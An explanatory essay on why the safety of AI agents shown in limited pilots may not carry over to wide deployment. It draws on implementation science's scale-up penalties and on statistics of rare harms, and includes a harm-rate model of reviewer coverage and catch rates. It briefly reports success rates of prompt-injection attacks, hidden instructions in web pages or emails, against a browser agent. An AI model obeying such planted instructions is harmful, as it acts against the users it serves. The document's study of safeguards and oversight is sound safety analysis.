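# Why safety properties shown in AI pilots may not survive wide deployment

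## What an AI pilot shows and what wide deployment assumes

An AI pilot is a limited, closely watched use of an AI system that helps an organisation decide whether to use it more widely. Many pilots now involve AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take actions such as running commands, editing records or sending messages. The people in a pilot are often volunteers, somebody has chosen the data, and the team that set it up is on hand. Wide deployment means routine use at many sites or by many people, run by ordinary staff without the pilot team, and it has none of these advantages by default. An agent's doing little harm in a pilot can therefore look like better evidence that it is safe to use widely than it is.

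A parenting course or medical treatment that succeeds in a small trial often does less good when ordinary staff deliver it to large numbers of people. Implementation science, the study of how tested programs fare in ordinary use, has measured this drop in benefit and looked for its causes. Its findings are relevant to AI agents to the extent that an agent's harmlessness in a pilot also depended on tasks that people had to carry out.

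### Agents, pilots and deployments

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The company examined close to a million tool calls, the single steps in which a model runs code or contacts another program. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard to stop a harmful action before it takes effect, such as a restricted permission or a person who must approve the action. In 73%, a human seemed to be involved in some way. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls, and manual checks showed that Claude sometimes classified a call as involving a human when none was involved. The true share is therefore probably lower, but people are still a normal part of keeping agents safe.

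The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, makes them list their AI uses every year and distinguish pilots from operational uses. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a pilot as a use that an agency has deployed "in a limited test or pilot capacity", and an operational use as one that the agency actively authorises or uses to support its work. The definition of a pilot is close to circular, but an OMB memorandum of April 2025 had already set firmer conditions. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer must certify it, and people who may deal with the AI should be able to opt in and out where possible. A pilot that meets these conditions is exempt from OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI, which include testing before deployment, continuing monitoring and training for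 operators, though the agency must still apply them where practicable.

An opt-in pilot draws willing people. It may also have fewer formal safeguards than the deployment that follows, whereas people usually worry that it has more.

Both the users and the main safeguard changed when Anthropic's browser agent went from pilot to wide release. In August 2025 the company gave 1,000 subscribers a version of Claude that could click, type and fill in forms in the Chrome browser. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, it wanted trusted testers without safety-critical or otherwise sensitive setups, advised them to start with websites they trusted, and had the agent ask before high-risk actions such as purchases. These precautions mattered because, in Anthropic's own tests, attackers who hid instructions in web pages or emails succeeded 11.2% of the time even with the new defences.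 The following year Anthropic opened the agent to every paying customer. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the agent no longer needs a person's approval for each action. Instead, an automated check compares the action with the user's request and blocks a mismatch, unless the user switches back to approving by hand. To its credit, Anthropic based the wider release on new tests with stronger attacks as well as the pilot's record.

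### Why safety belongs to the whole arrangement

A safety property is a claim that harm stays below a stated rate under stated conditions, such as "This agent makes fewer than one wrongful refund in a thousand when a trained clerk approves each refund." That rate describes the combination of the agent, the clerk, the customer records the agent reads, and the procedure that puts each refund on the clerk's screen. If the clerk is removed, the rate no longer describes the system in use.

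Safety engineers have long held that a machine's safety emerges from the way its parts interact, including people and organisations, so an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI. Its most relevant case is Boeing's 737 MAX-8 airliner. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft, it argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The airliner's version had key differences that nobody told the pilots about, and a series of fatal accidents followed. An organisation makes the same kind of argument when it offers a successful AI pilot as evidence that wide deployment will be safe.

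Radpour (2026) gives an illustrative example in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. Suppose a laboratory worker spots 80% of hazards, an AI assistant spots 70%, and their misses are unrelated. Then 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards get past both. If the worker is tired on a night shift and spots only 50%, 15% get past both, two and a half times as many, even though the assistant is exactly as good as before. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the misses are unrelated. Radpour warns that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to the AI uncritically, so that human and machine go wrong together.

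Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that, with few exceptions, one cannot even ask a safety question about a model on its own. For example, a phishing email looks like any other email, and the malice is in the web page it links to, which the model never sees. But their argument is mainly about misuse, and they grant that it applies less strongly to accidents. An office agent that deletes the wrong file is much closer to an accident. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures do make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the system or the deployment.

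O'Keefe seems right about that. In Anthropic's later tests of the browser agent without extra safeguards, hidden instructions that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the newer Opus 5. The newer model did much better, but its rate could differ in other deployments because it depends on the attacks the testers chose and on what the agent had access to. Anthropic came to a similar view of autonomy from its usage data, finding that how independently an agent acts depends on the model, how the user supervises it and how the product works, so tests before deployment cannot fully describe it.

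### Whether a thing works and whether people do it

If safety depends partly on people carrying something out, it matters how reliably they do so, which is the subject of implementation science. In *Implementation science made too simple*, Curran (2020) introduces the field to students using a deliberately vague term, "the thing", for whatever is being carried out, such as a treatment or a prevention program. Effectiveness research tests whether the thing works, while implementation research studies how best to help people and places do it, and measures how much of it they do and how well.

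Researchers usually test an intervention in two kinds of trial. An efficacy trial tests whether it can work under favourable, controlled conditions. *Tempering implementation optimism* (Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drug tested in a hospital with precise dosing and professional oversight. An effectiveness trial would test whether the same drug does work in practice, in patients who also have other illnesses and receive ordinary medical supervision. Scale-up follows, when many more sites adopt the intervention. In the simplest case, these sites closely resemble the ones that tested it. If the population or the delivery system is new, the earlier evidence carries less weight.

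Nilsen and colleagues add that the same distinction applies to implementation. Studies of how to get staff to adopt a practice often bring in outside facilitators, extra training and money, and recruit organisations that are already keen. A stretched clinic without these advantages may not achieve what the study sites did. Even effectiveness trials often come with additional resources and closer monitoring, and people can behave differently because they know they are being studied. Their debate paper argues for the distinction but does not measure how much difference the support makes.

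A pilot can test fairly well whether human approval stops an agent's harmful actions when an attentive person looks at every action. But a pilot with a hand-picked team provides little evidence about whether reviewers in forty offices will still look at every action attentively eight months later. The Claude for Chrome pilot reproduced only some of the conditions of wide deployment. It involved real browsing on real websites, which Anthropic said its internal tests could not replicate, but the users were selected and warned in advance.

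### The harm rate

A little algebra keeps the agent's behaviour apart from the work of its reviewers. It needs three quantities:

- *p*, the attempt rate, is the share of the agent's actions that would do harm if nothing stopped them.
- *r*, the coverage, is the share of harmful attempts that reach a reviewer.
- *c*, the catch rate, is the share of harmful attempts reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops.

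A harmful attempt need not be intentional. An agent that misreads a date and is about to delete the wrong record is making one. The reviewer may be a person or an automated check. Because *r* is measured over harmful attempts, not all actions, an organisation that reviews only the riskiest tenth of actions may have a coverage well above 10%.

A harmful attempt can get through in two ways. It may never reach a reviewer, which is the fate of a share 1 − *r*. Or it may reach a reviewer who lets it pass, which is the fate of a share *r*(1 − *c*). Together these make 1 − *rc*. Multiplying by the attempt rate gives the harm rate *h*, the share of all the agent's actions that do harm:

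*h* = *p*(1 − *rc*)

In a hypothetical pilot, an agent performs 2,000 actions a month, and 0.5% of them, or ten, would do harm if nothing stopped them. A person reviews every action (*r* = 100%) and catches nine of the ten harmful ones (*c* = 90%), so one gets through. The harm rate is 0.005 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0005, or one action in 2,000.

We know all the numbers in this pilot because it is invented. The people running a real pilot would have records of the nine stopped attempts, but would learn of the tenth only if somebody noticed the damage.

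The pilot result to compare with the results of social programs is *rc*, not *h*, because a program's effect is the difference between how things went with it and how they would have gone without it. Without review, the harm rate in the invented pilot would be *p*, or ten actions a month. With review, it is one. Review therefore removes nine tenths of the harm, and this share is *rc*. Medical researchers express a vaccine's efficacy in the same way, as the share of cases it prevents.

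The harm rate alone doesn't show whether review prevented any harm. A more careful agent, with an attempt rate of 0.05% and no review, would also do harm once in 2,000 actions, and it would have no safeguard effect to lose. When implementation scientists find that programs lose part of their effect at scale, this suggests that *rc* may fall in wide deployment, but it is not direct evidence about *p*.

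Public health estimates a program's impact with a product of the same form. *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (Glasgow, Vogt and Boles, 1999) proposed judging programs on five dimensions: reach, efficacy, adoption, implementation and maintenance. Healthcare Economist's *How to use the RE-AIM framework to evaluate public health interventions* (2024) gives the formula that links the first two, impact = reach × efficacy, and credits it to Abrams and colleagues (1996). Coverage corresponds to reach, and the catch rate to efficacy among those reached. A perfect reviewer who sees half the harmful attempts stops as many as a reviewer who sees them all and misses half.

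In one respect, the comparison makes safeguards look better than they are. People who run a course care about the effect it achieves, but people who live with an agent care about the share of harm that remains, 1 − *rc*. If *rc* falls from 90% to 80%, review keeps eight ninths of its effect, but the harm rate doubles because the remaining share rises from 10% to 20%.

### The inference from pilot to deployment

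An organisation that moves from a good pilot to wide deployment relies on something like the following argument, usually without writing it down. The argument assumes that the agent's model and tools stay the same.

1. The pilot measured *h* correctly.
2. The wide deployment will use the same safeguards.
3. As large a share of harmful attempts will reach a reviewer.
4. Reviewers will catch as large a share of the attempts that reach them.
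5. The agent will meet similar data, and so will attempt harm about as often.

Therefore the harm rate in wide deployment will be about what it was in the pilot.

The argument is valid, since *h* stays the same if *p*, *r* and *c* do. But any of its five premises can fail while the other four hold. The pilot may have been lucky, with one harmful action in a month when the long-run average is three. A busy site may drop the approval step. The workload may outgrow the reviewers, so that they are as careful as before but see a smaller share of it. Or they may still see all of it but stop reading it. Live records may also be messier than those chosen for the pilot, so that the agent errs more often even though review is as good as it was. The following sections test these premises against the evidence.

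Older prediction systems give some reason for caution about the last premise. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance can vary widely even between settings that look alike, and that buyers often cannot rely on vendors' figures. For example, in an outside validation, a widely deployed model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, missed 67% of the patients who had the condition while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. That model made predictions and took no actions, so these figures do not transfer to agents.

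Premises can also fail together. Unfamiliar data may lead the agent to make new kinds of mistakes that reviewers have not learned to recognise, so *p* rises while *c* falls. Not every failure increases harm. An organisation that replaces a bored reviewer with a better automated check has broken the second premise but may have lowered the harm rate. Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion is only about a rate. An agent that does harm once in 2,000 actions will do harm more often in a month when it performs more actions, and the organisation still has to decide how many harms it can accept.

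## How much program effects shrink between trial and scale

Prevention scientists, who test programs to prevent problems such as crime and drug use, once assumed that a program that succeeded in efficacy and effectiveness trials would probably have similar effects at scale if people delivered it faithfully. The argument from AI pilot to deployment rests on a similar assumption. But some prevention programs with strong early results failed to repeat them, so the field revised its standards. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (2015) calls for a rigorous evaluation of the scale-up itself.

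Researchers in several fields have compared the effects of programs before and after scale-up. Most programs became less effective, many of them much less, and a few became more effective. The reasons for the losses are harder to establish than the losses themselves.

### Retained share

Researchers call the loss of effect at scale the scale-up penalty, or voltage drop. It is often easier to work with what is left, the retained share:

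retained share = (effect at scale ÷ effect in the earlier trial) × 100%

The penalty is 100% minus the retained share. Lane, McCrabb and colleagues (2021), in *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up*, applied this formula to programs such as Healthy Dads, Healthy Kids, which is for fathers and their children. Fathers in the program were ahead of the control group by 2,139 steps a day in the earlier trial and by 1,258 in the wider trial, which moved the workshops from a university to local schools. The retained share was 1,258 ÷ 2,139 = 58.8%, so the penalty was 41.2%. A share above 100% means the effect was larger at scale, and a negative share means it changed direction.

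Researchers often confuse the share of an effect retained with the share lost, so published figures need some care. Lane and colleagues found a median retained share of 58.8% but wrote that over half of the effect might be lost. They also wrote in one passage that an earlier review of crime prevention programs found effects 55% lower at scale, and in another that it found effects retained 55% of their size. The abstract of that review, *Understanding and Quantifying the Scale-Up Penalty* (Yohros and Welsh, 2019), gives neither figure. It reports penalties from 0 to 50% across six studies, with one study ranging from a negative penalty to 71%.

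### Physical activity programs

Lane and colleagues searched for programs that had a significant effect on physical activity in a randomised trial and were then deliberately delivered more widely. They found ten, six of which still significantly improved at least one measure of activity at scale.

Fewer programs allowed a comparison of effect sizes. The review's text gives the number as seven in one place and six in another, and its results table lists six pairs of studies with nine shared measures. The share of the trial effect retained at scale ranged from 25.0% to 132.3%, with a median of 58.8%.

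That median comes from the fathers' steps in Healthy Dads, Healthy Kids, and the maximum of 132.3% comes from the children's steps in the same program. EuroFIT, a men's lifestyle program tested in four European countries, retained 68.7% of its effect on activity when measured at 12 weeks and 105.9% at 12 months. The share of its effect that a single program retains may therefore depend on whose behaviour researchers measure and when.

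Some of the comparisons are also weak. In two of the six pairs, the wider study had no control group, so the reviewers had to use changes over time among participants, which include changes that would have happened without the program, such as people becoming more active in summer. The timing also differed for Go4Fun, a program for children with obesity, where the reviewers compared a heart-rate improvement after ten weeks with one after six months in the earlier trial. In a third pair, a school program called SCORES, the earlier trial had found 5.7 extra minutes of activity a day, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The retained share is the wider study's effect divided by the earlier trial's, so when both are uncertain, it is more uncertain than either.

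Reasonable changes to the calculation shift the median considerably. Leaving out the two pairs without control groups raises it from 58.8% to 68.7%. Keeping all six pairs but averaging within each program first, so that no program counts twice, lowers it to about 42%. The evidence supports the claim that these programs usually lost a substantial part of their effect, but not a precise estimate of how much.

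### Experts, extra support and other biases

Researchers have also studied which features of a small study make its results hard to repeat. Beets, Weaver and colleagues (2020), in *Identification and evaluation of risk of generalizability biases*, defined generalisability biases as features of a pilot that will not scale or generalise to the next stage of testing. Two of the most common are delivery by experts and extra support for the people delivering the program.

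One of their examples has several biases. In the early study, a qualified physical education teacher gave children 19 lessons over ten months. In the later one, ordinary class teachers gave six lessons over seven weeks, and the researchers relied on the children's own reports instead of objective measurements. Their example of extra support is a school health program whose consultants made 3,089 visits in two and a half years to give teachers feedback, demonstrate lessons and teach alongside them. A later version of that program offered no ongoing on-site support.

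These researchers use a standardised effect size to compare results measured in different units. It is the difference between the program group's average and the comparison group's, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Suppose people in an alcohol program drink an average of 12 units a week, people in the comparison group drink 16, and the standard deviation is 10. The standardised effect is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If the effect fell by 0.24 in a larger trial, the program would retain 0.16, or 40% of its original effect. A program that started at 0.8 and fell by the same amount would retain 70%.

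Beets and colleagues compared 39 pilots on childhood obesity with larger trials of the same or similar programs. The standardised effect fell by about 0.33 where experts delivered the pilot but not the larger trial, and by only 0.02 where they delivered both. It fell by 0.35 where the larger trial removed the pilot's extra support, and by 0.13 where it kept that support. This is fairly good evidence that who delivers a program matters, although nobody assigned these sources of bias at random, and pairs with one often had others.

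The same group of researchers then looked beyond obesity. Von Klinggraeff, Pfledderer and colleagues (2024), in *Are the Risk of Generalizability Biases Generalizable?*, compared preliminary and larger studies of programs on tobacco, alcohol, violence between people, and behaviours that spread sexually transmitted infections. Their main analysis covered 47 pairs and 156 effects:

| Bias in the preliminary study | Average fall in standardised effect |
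|---|---|
| Present, then removed in the larger trial | 0.38 |
| Present, and carried forward into the larger trial | 0.19 |
| None present | 0.24 |

Effects fell more where a bias was removed than where it was carried forward, as the theory predicts, but the estimates are imprecise, and the researchers acknowledge that the groups did not differ markedly. Even where the researchers found no bias (last row), effects fell by 0.24 on average, well over half the fall where a bias was removed. Some of this may come from biases not reported in the published articles, and some from selective publication of pilots with favorable results. Either way, a pilot team that avoids every bias on the list should still expect a smaller effect later.

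Beets and colleagues found these biases about as often in well-funded pilots as in cheaper ones. This suggests that small budgets, which may leave the lead researcher to deliver the program in person, are not the main cause. The need to impress funders may matter more. In *Early-stage studies to larger-scale trials*, von Klinggraeff, Dugger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 obesity researchers who had run both pilots and larger trials. Fifteen considered pilot work essential to winning funds for a larger trial. Most agreed that pilots were likely to exaggerate a program's effect, and they blamed close oversight, unusually motivated participants and subjective measures.

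### English school programs

The largest drops in effect in this literature come from trials in English schools. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials of teaching methods, takes promising programs from an efficacy trial to a larger effectiveness trial. *Scale-up of EEF efficacy trials to effectiveness trials* (Maxwell, Stiell and colleagues, 2021) compared the standardised effects of seven programs that had completed both trials by 2019.

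| Program | Efficacy trial | Effectiveness trial | New age group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch Up Literacy | 0.12 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Catch Up Numeracy | 0.21 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Grammar for Writing | 0.17 | −0.02 | No |
| Mathematical Reasoning | 0.075 | 0.08 | No |
| Switch-on Reading | 0.24 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Thinking, Doing, Talking Science | 0.22 | 0.01 | No |
| Improving Writing Quality | 0.74 | 0.01 | Yes |

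The average effect fell from 0.25 to 0.01, less than 5% of its original size. One extreme result, for Improving Writing Quality, raised the first average a lot, but the average effect of the other six programs still fell from 0.17 to 0.01.

Not all of this shrinkage is due to scale. Four of the programs moved to a different age group, and Maxwell and colleagues question whether they were genuine scale-ups. Switch-on Reading, for example, went from secondary pupils to children in the first years of primary school. Two of the efficacy trials also randomly assigned individual pupils, while all the effectiveness trials randomly assigned whole groups, which tends to produce smaller effects. But these changes cannot account for all of the shrinkage, because the average effect of the three programs that kept their age group still fell from about 0.16 to 0.02.

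The foundation had also chosen programs that did well in their first trials. The average effect for these seven was 0.25, compared with 0.04 across all the efficacy trials in its wider review. A program that does exceptionally well in its first trial has often had some luck, so its next result is likely to be lower even if nobody changes anything.

Interviews with the developers suggest that the programs were also delivered less well at scale. In four of the seven programs, the developers trained teachers themselves for the efficacy trial but trained other people to do it for the effectiveness trial. The trainers for Improving Writing Quality got only half a day's preparation, because the developer wrongly assumed that they already understood self-regulation, an idea central to the program. Grammar for Writing replaced coaching for clusters of schools with three days of training for large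 groups of teachers, largely to save money.

Some developers had also stopped checking quality, because the foundation wanted effectiveness trials to reflect real-world conditions and they took this to mean that they should not intervene. Maxwell and colleagues object that organisations experienced in working at scale normally do monitor their trainers. If so, part of the loss of effect came from a mistaken idea of ordinary delivery.

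The developers' accounts may be biased, since people whose program has just failed a large trial have reason to blame its delivery or the trial's design. Poor delivery also doesn't easily explain the Catch Up results. The developers of those programs said they had already been working nationally and had changed nothing in their approach between the two trials, yet both effects disappeared. The new age groups, or luck in the earlier trials, may explain those results better.

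### Programs that kept their effect

Mathematical Reasoning's effect went from 0.075 to 0.08 in the larger trial, retaining 107% of its original size. A national centre for mathematics teaching ran that trial with an established organisation and already vetted trainers, and the developers helped design and deliver the training. But the original effect was small, and the foundation has only one such success compared with six losses.

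A study in Norway tested for a scale-up penalty more directly. It examined Parent Management Training, which teaches parents of children with behaviour problems to encourage good behaviour and discipline effectively. An earlier cost-benefit study had assumed a 40% penalty for the program. The Norwegian study, *Is There a Scale-up Penalty?* (Tommeraas and Ogden, 2015), compared 59 families from an effectiveness trial with 263 who received the program as it spread through the country's public services.

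As the program grew, its therapists had less formal education. In the first generation, trained by the program's American founders, 70% had at least six years of higher education, compared with 19% in the third. Yet Tommeraas and Ogden found no significant difference in how much the children improved, and suggested a penalty of zero. They thought the most likely reason was a permanent, government-funded national centre. Each new therapist trained for 18 months. To stay certified, therapists had to attend 85% of their supervision meetings and submit two to eight videotaped sessions a year, which let the centre check that they were still following the program.

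This is real evidence that a loss can be avoided, but the study is too weak to show that there was none. The earlier phase had so few families that the comparison could easily miss a moderate loss. The comparison included no control group from either phase, and about a third of the families in the wider phase dropped out, a much larger share than before. In the raw scores, parents' ratings of aggressive and disruptive behaviour improved by about seven points in both phases, but teachers' ratings improved by 6.6 points in the earlier phase and only 1.3 in the wider one. Part of that gap may be because the later children had milder problems to start with, and the adjusted analysis found no significant difference in the teachers' reports taken together. The safest reading is that Norway avoided a large loss at home, but it is less certain that it did so at school.

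A program's effect can shrink at scale even when staff deliver it as planned. Choose to Move helps inactive older people in British Columbia become more active and meet others. McKay, Macdonald and colleagues (2023), in *What is the 'voltage drop' when an effective health promoting intervention*, compared its first two phases, which reached 534 people, with a third that reached 1,668. Coaches held every planned group meeting in the programs that the main evaluation covered, and nearly all of them reported using the program's materials most or all of the time. Even so, the third phase retained a median of 52.6% of the earlier effect across outcomes. After three months, participants had gained 0.9 active days a week, compared with 1.4 in the earlier phases.

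The benefit for social isolation, by contrast, nearly doubled. Before the third phase, the team had revised the meetings and the coaches' training to emphasize social contact more. It had also reduced the number of individual check-ins and stopped requiring coaches to be certified fitness leaders or kinesiologists. It seems plausible that these changes helped one outcome at the expense of another, but neither phase had a control group that could confirm this. People who scale up a program nearly always redesign it, so the version they deploy may differ substantially from the one that was tested.

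*Evidence-Based Mental Health at Scale* (2025) describes a digital mental health benefit that employers offer their staff. The number of people covered rose 37-fold in three and a half years, from about 260,000 to 9.6 million, and improvement in depression and anxiety became larger over that time. The researchers compared this improvement with what earlier studies would predict from usual care, so a change in who signed up could explain some of the gain.

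### What carries over to AI agents

These losses give an organisation a reason to expect the safeguard effect, *rc*, to fall in wide deployment when people do the reviewing. The programs also suggest where to look for the loss, although researchers are still unsure how much each cause contributes. *Adaptations to scale-up an early childhood education and care physical activity intervention*, a study of a childcare program, describes the reasons for the penalty as poorly understood. The likely causes have fairly close counterparts in a deployment:

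- Experts deliver the pilot. The reviewers may be the people who configured the agent and know its usual mistakes. Ordinary staff who replace them may have a lower catch rate, *c*.
- Extra support disappears. In a pilot, somebody notices when an office skips the approval step and puts it right. Without that person, coverage, *r*, may fall. A change of organisation can do similar damage, as when Kenya's government took over a contract-teacher program that a charity had run successfully.
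- Preparation gets thinner. Half a day of training for trainers has an obvious equivalent in a short video about approving an agent's requests.
- Staff become scarce. California found this when it cut class sizes across the state and suddenly needed many more teachers. A shortage of reviewers would reduce the share of harmful attempts that anyone sees.
- The pilot is short. In one of the pairs that Beets and colleagues studied, a four-week pilot preceded a 17-week trial. Four weeks of attentive approvals are weak evidence about the fourth month.
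- The users or the data change. This can affect both *p* and *c*, much as a reading program for teenagers may not suit six-year-olds.
- The measurement changes. A pilot team may search the records for damage, while a deployed system relies on complaints. The recorded harm rate could then fall while the true rate rises.

The percentage of a social program's effect that survives at scale does not carry over to an AI agent's safeguards. Even a well-measured average would be misleading, because the same retained share can mean very different things. Economists who estimate the value of public health programs are also tempted to apply a single percentage. *How Is Scale Incorporated Into the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* (2025) describes one study that assumed half of the effect found in experiments would survive in ordinary use.

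In the invented pilot, review stopped 90% of harmful attempts. If *rc* kept 58.8% of its value, it would fall to 53%, and the share of harmful attempts getting through would rise from 10% to 47%, making harm 4.7 times as frequent. If review had stopped only half of the attempts in the pilot, the same proportional drop would raise the share getting through from 50% to 71%, making harm 1.4 times as frequent. A retained share of 132%, at the other end of the range, would mean that the first organisation's reviewers stopped 119% of harmful attempts, which is impossible because the share stopped, unlike steps per day, cannot exceed 100%.

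An organisation could calculate its own retained share by measuring *rc* the same way in the pilot and after wide deployment, if it kept the safeguard unchanged long enough to compare the two. A clean comparison would not have been possible for Anthropic's browser agent, because the company changed the default from human approval to an automated check.

Before deployment, it is more useful to ask how much of its effect review could lose before the harm rate exceeded *H*, the highest the organisation will accept. Some of the economic studies similarly calculate how large or lasting an effect a program needs to be worth its cost. For the organisation, *p*(1 − *rc*) must be no more than *H*, so *rc* must be at least 1 − *H*/*p*. If the organisation in the invented pilot will accept twice the pilot's harm rate, or one harmful action in 1,000, *rc* must be at least 1 − 0.001/0.005 = 80%. Review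 must then retain eight ninths (89%) of its effect, even if the agent attempts harm no more often than before. Two of the nine measures in the physical activity review retained that much.

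## What a small and selected pilot can establish about rare harms

An organisation can keep everything the same after a pilot and still see more harm in wide deployment. The pilot's low harm rate may have been partly luck, as the English school programs' first results probably were, or the agent may have had unusually easy work.

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, sort the threats to scaling into three groups. The first is statistical inference, where the original finding is a fluke. The second is the population, where study participants differ from the people the program will later serve. The third is the situation, where staff, supervision or other aspects of delivery change. This third group includes fidelity, which is how closely people deliver a program as its designers tested it. Most implementation research has concentrated on fidelity, but a fluke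 or an unusual group of participants can make a result misleading before anyone tries to deliver the program widely.

### How often a positive finding is true

It is tempting to think that if studies have a false-positive rate of 5%, then 95% of their positive findings are true. The real share also depends on how many of the programs under study work at all. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by Maniadis, Tufano and List for the post-study probability (PSP), which is the probability that a statistically significant finding is true:

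PSP = (1 − *θ*)*ω* / [(1 − *θ*)*ω* + *η*(1 − *ω*)]

Here *ω* is the prior, the share of such programs that work. The power, 1 − *θ*, is the chance that a study detects a program that works. The false-positive rate, *η*, is the chance that a study finds an effect in a program that has none.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 programs, 10% of which work, with a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. They get positive findings for 80 of the 100 programs that work and 45 of the 900 that don't. The probability that a positive finding is true is therefore 80 ÷ 125 = 64%, even if every researcher was careful and honest. If the studies are small and have a power of only 20%, the probability is 31%. A second, independent success would raise the 64% to about 97%. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues propose that governments wait for a probability of at least 95% before adopting a program, though they admit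 that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

In a safety pilot, the positive finding is a clean record, and the false-positive rate is the chance that an unsafe agent gets through without doing harm. That chance depends on the length of the pilot and isn't fixed at 5%. Suppose half the agents an organisation might try are safe and do harm once in 100,000 actions, while the other half do harm once in 1,000. In a pilot of 1,000 actions, an unsafe agent has a 37% chance of a clean record and a safe one has a 99% chance, so an agent with a clean record has a 73% chance of being safe. After only 100 clean actions, that chance is 52%, hardly better than the 50% the organisation started with, and after 3,000 it is 95%.

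### The rule of three

A pilot with no observed harms also puts an upper limit on the harm rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained how to calculate this limit for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. If something has not happened in *n* patients, and *n* is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

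The derivation is short. If an agent's harm rate is *h* and its actions are independent, the chance that it does no harm in *n* actions is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *h* that would make a clean record just 5% likely:

(1 − *h*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *h*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *h* is small, ln(1 − *h*) is close to −*h*, so *h* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true harm rate were any higher, fewer than one pilot in twenty would record no harm.

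| Actions in a clean pilot | Upper limit on the harm rate | Harms a month at that limit, with 200,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 |

A pilot of 3,000 actions with no observed harms is thus compatible with 200 harms a month in a deployment that performs 200,000 actions a month. Lowering that limit to one harm a month would require a pilot of 600,000 actions with no observed harms, equal to three months of full deployment.

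These figures also assume that somebody notices every harm. If the pilot team would notice only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, so the limit is not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule on this ground, particularly when people use it to compare options. Suppose a clerk has made ten harmful mistakes in 10,000 actions and a new agent has made none in 300. The rule gives the agent a limit of 1 in 100, while the clerk's measured rate is 1 in 1,000. This doesn't show that the agent is ten times as dangerous, since its limit is high only because its pilot was short. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) describe the rule in a way that is harder to misuse: after seeing no cases among *n* patients, one could quite possibly see three among another *n*.

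Similar uncertainty remains when a pilot does record a harm. In the invented pilot of 2,000 actions, one harmful action got through. The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the true rate of about 4.7 ÷ 2,000, or one in 420, which is nearly five times the measured rate.

The pilot provides even less evidence about the reviewers, because only the ten harmful attempts tested them, out of 2,000 actions. Reviewers who caught nine of the ten might catch only 61% in the long run. Even if they had caught all ten, their true catch rate could be as low as 74%. A careful agent makes few harmful attempts, which leaves even less evidence of how well its reviewers catch them.

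### Mistakes that come in runs

The rule of three assumes that observations are independent, which is reasonable for unrelated patients but often wrong for an agent's actions. An agent that misreads the date format on one invoice from a supplier will probably misread it on all of that supplier's invoices.

Suppose an agent does harm once in 1,000 actions on average, but always in runs of 50 harmful actions. It then starts a run about once in 50,000 actions. If its harmful actions were independent, it would have a 5% chance of getting through a 3,000-action pilot without harm. Because they come in runs, the chance is 94%. The pilot is equivalent to only 60 independent trials, so if it finishes without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is one in 20 rather than one in 1,000.

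Nobody knows in advance how long the runs will be. But 3,000 actions from one office in one fortnight will involve the same forms, customers and software, so they are weaker evidence than 3,000 actions spread over many offices and months.

### Choosing the cleanest pilot

An organisation may try several agents, or several versions of one agent, and deploy whichever does best. Suppose it tries ten, each on 1,000 actions, and each does harm once in 1,000 actions on average. Each has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a clean record is 1 − 0.63¹⁰, or about 99%. On average, between three and four of them will have one. The agent it deploys is exactly as harmful as the others, although the organisation may believe it is safer.

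Al-Ubaydli and colleagues compare this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it, and the more bidders there are, the larger the winner's overestimate is likely to be. Similarly, among many programs, the one with the most impressive result is likely to owe more of it to luck than the others do.

The rule of three needs a correction when an organisation picks a spotless agent out of ten. If all ten agents did harm an average of three times in 1,000 actions, each would have a 5% chance of a clean pilot of that length, but the chance that at least one had a clean pilot would be 40%. The organisation should therefore use a limit of about 5.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*. A similar correction applies if it adjusts a single agent after every harm and restarts the count until it gets a clean month, though some of the adjustments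 may have helped.

It still makes sense to choose the agent with the cleanest record, because if the agents do differ, that one is more likely to be among the safer ones.

Research on nudges shows how large the effects of selection can be. A nudge is a small change, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that steers people's choices without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test nudges for government agencies. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people. In the journal trials, nudges increased the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70%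 of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges themselves.

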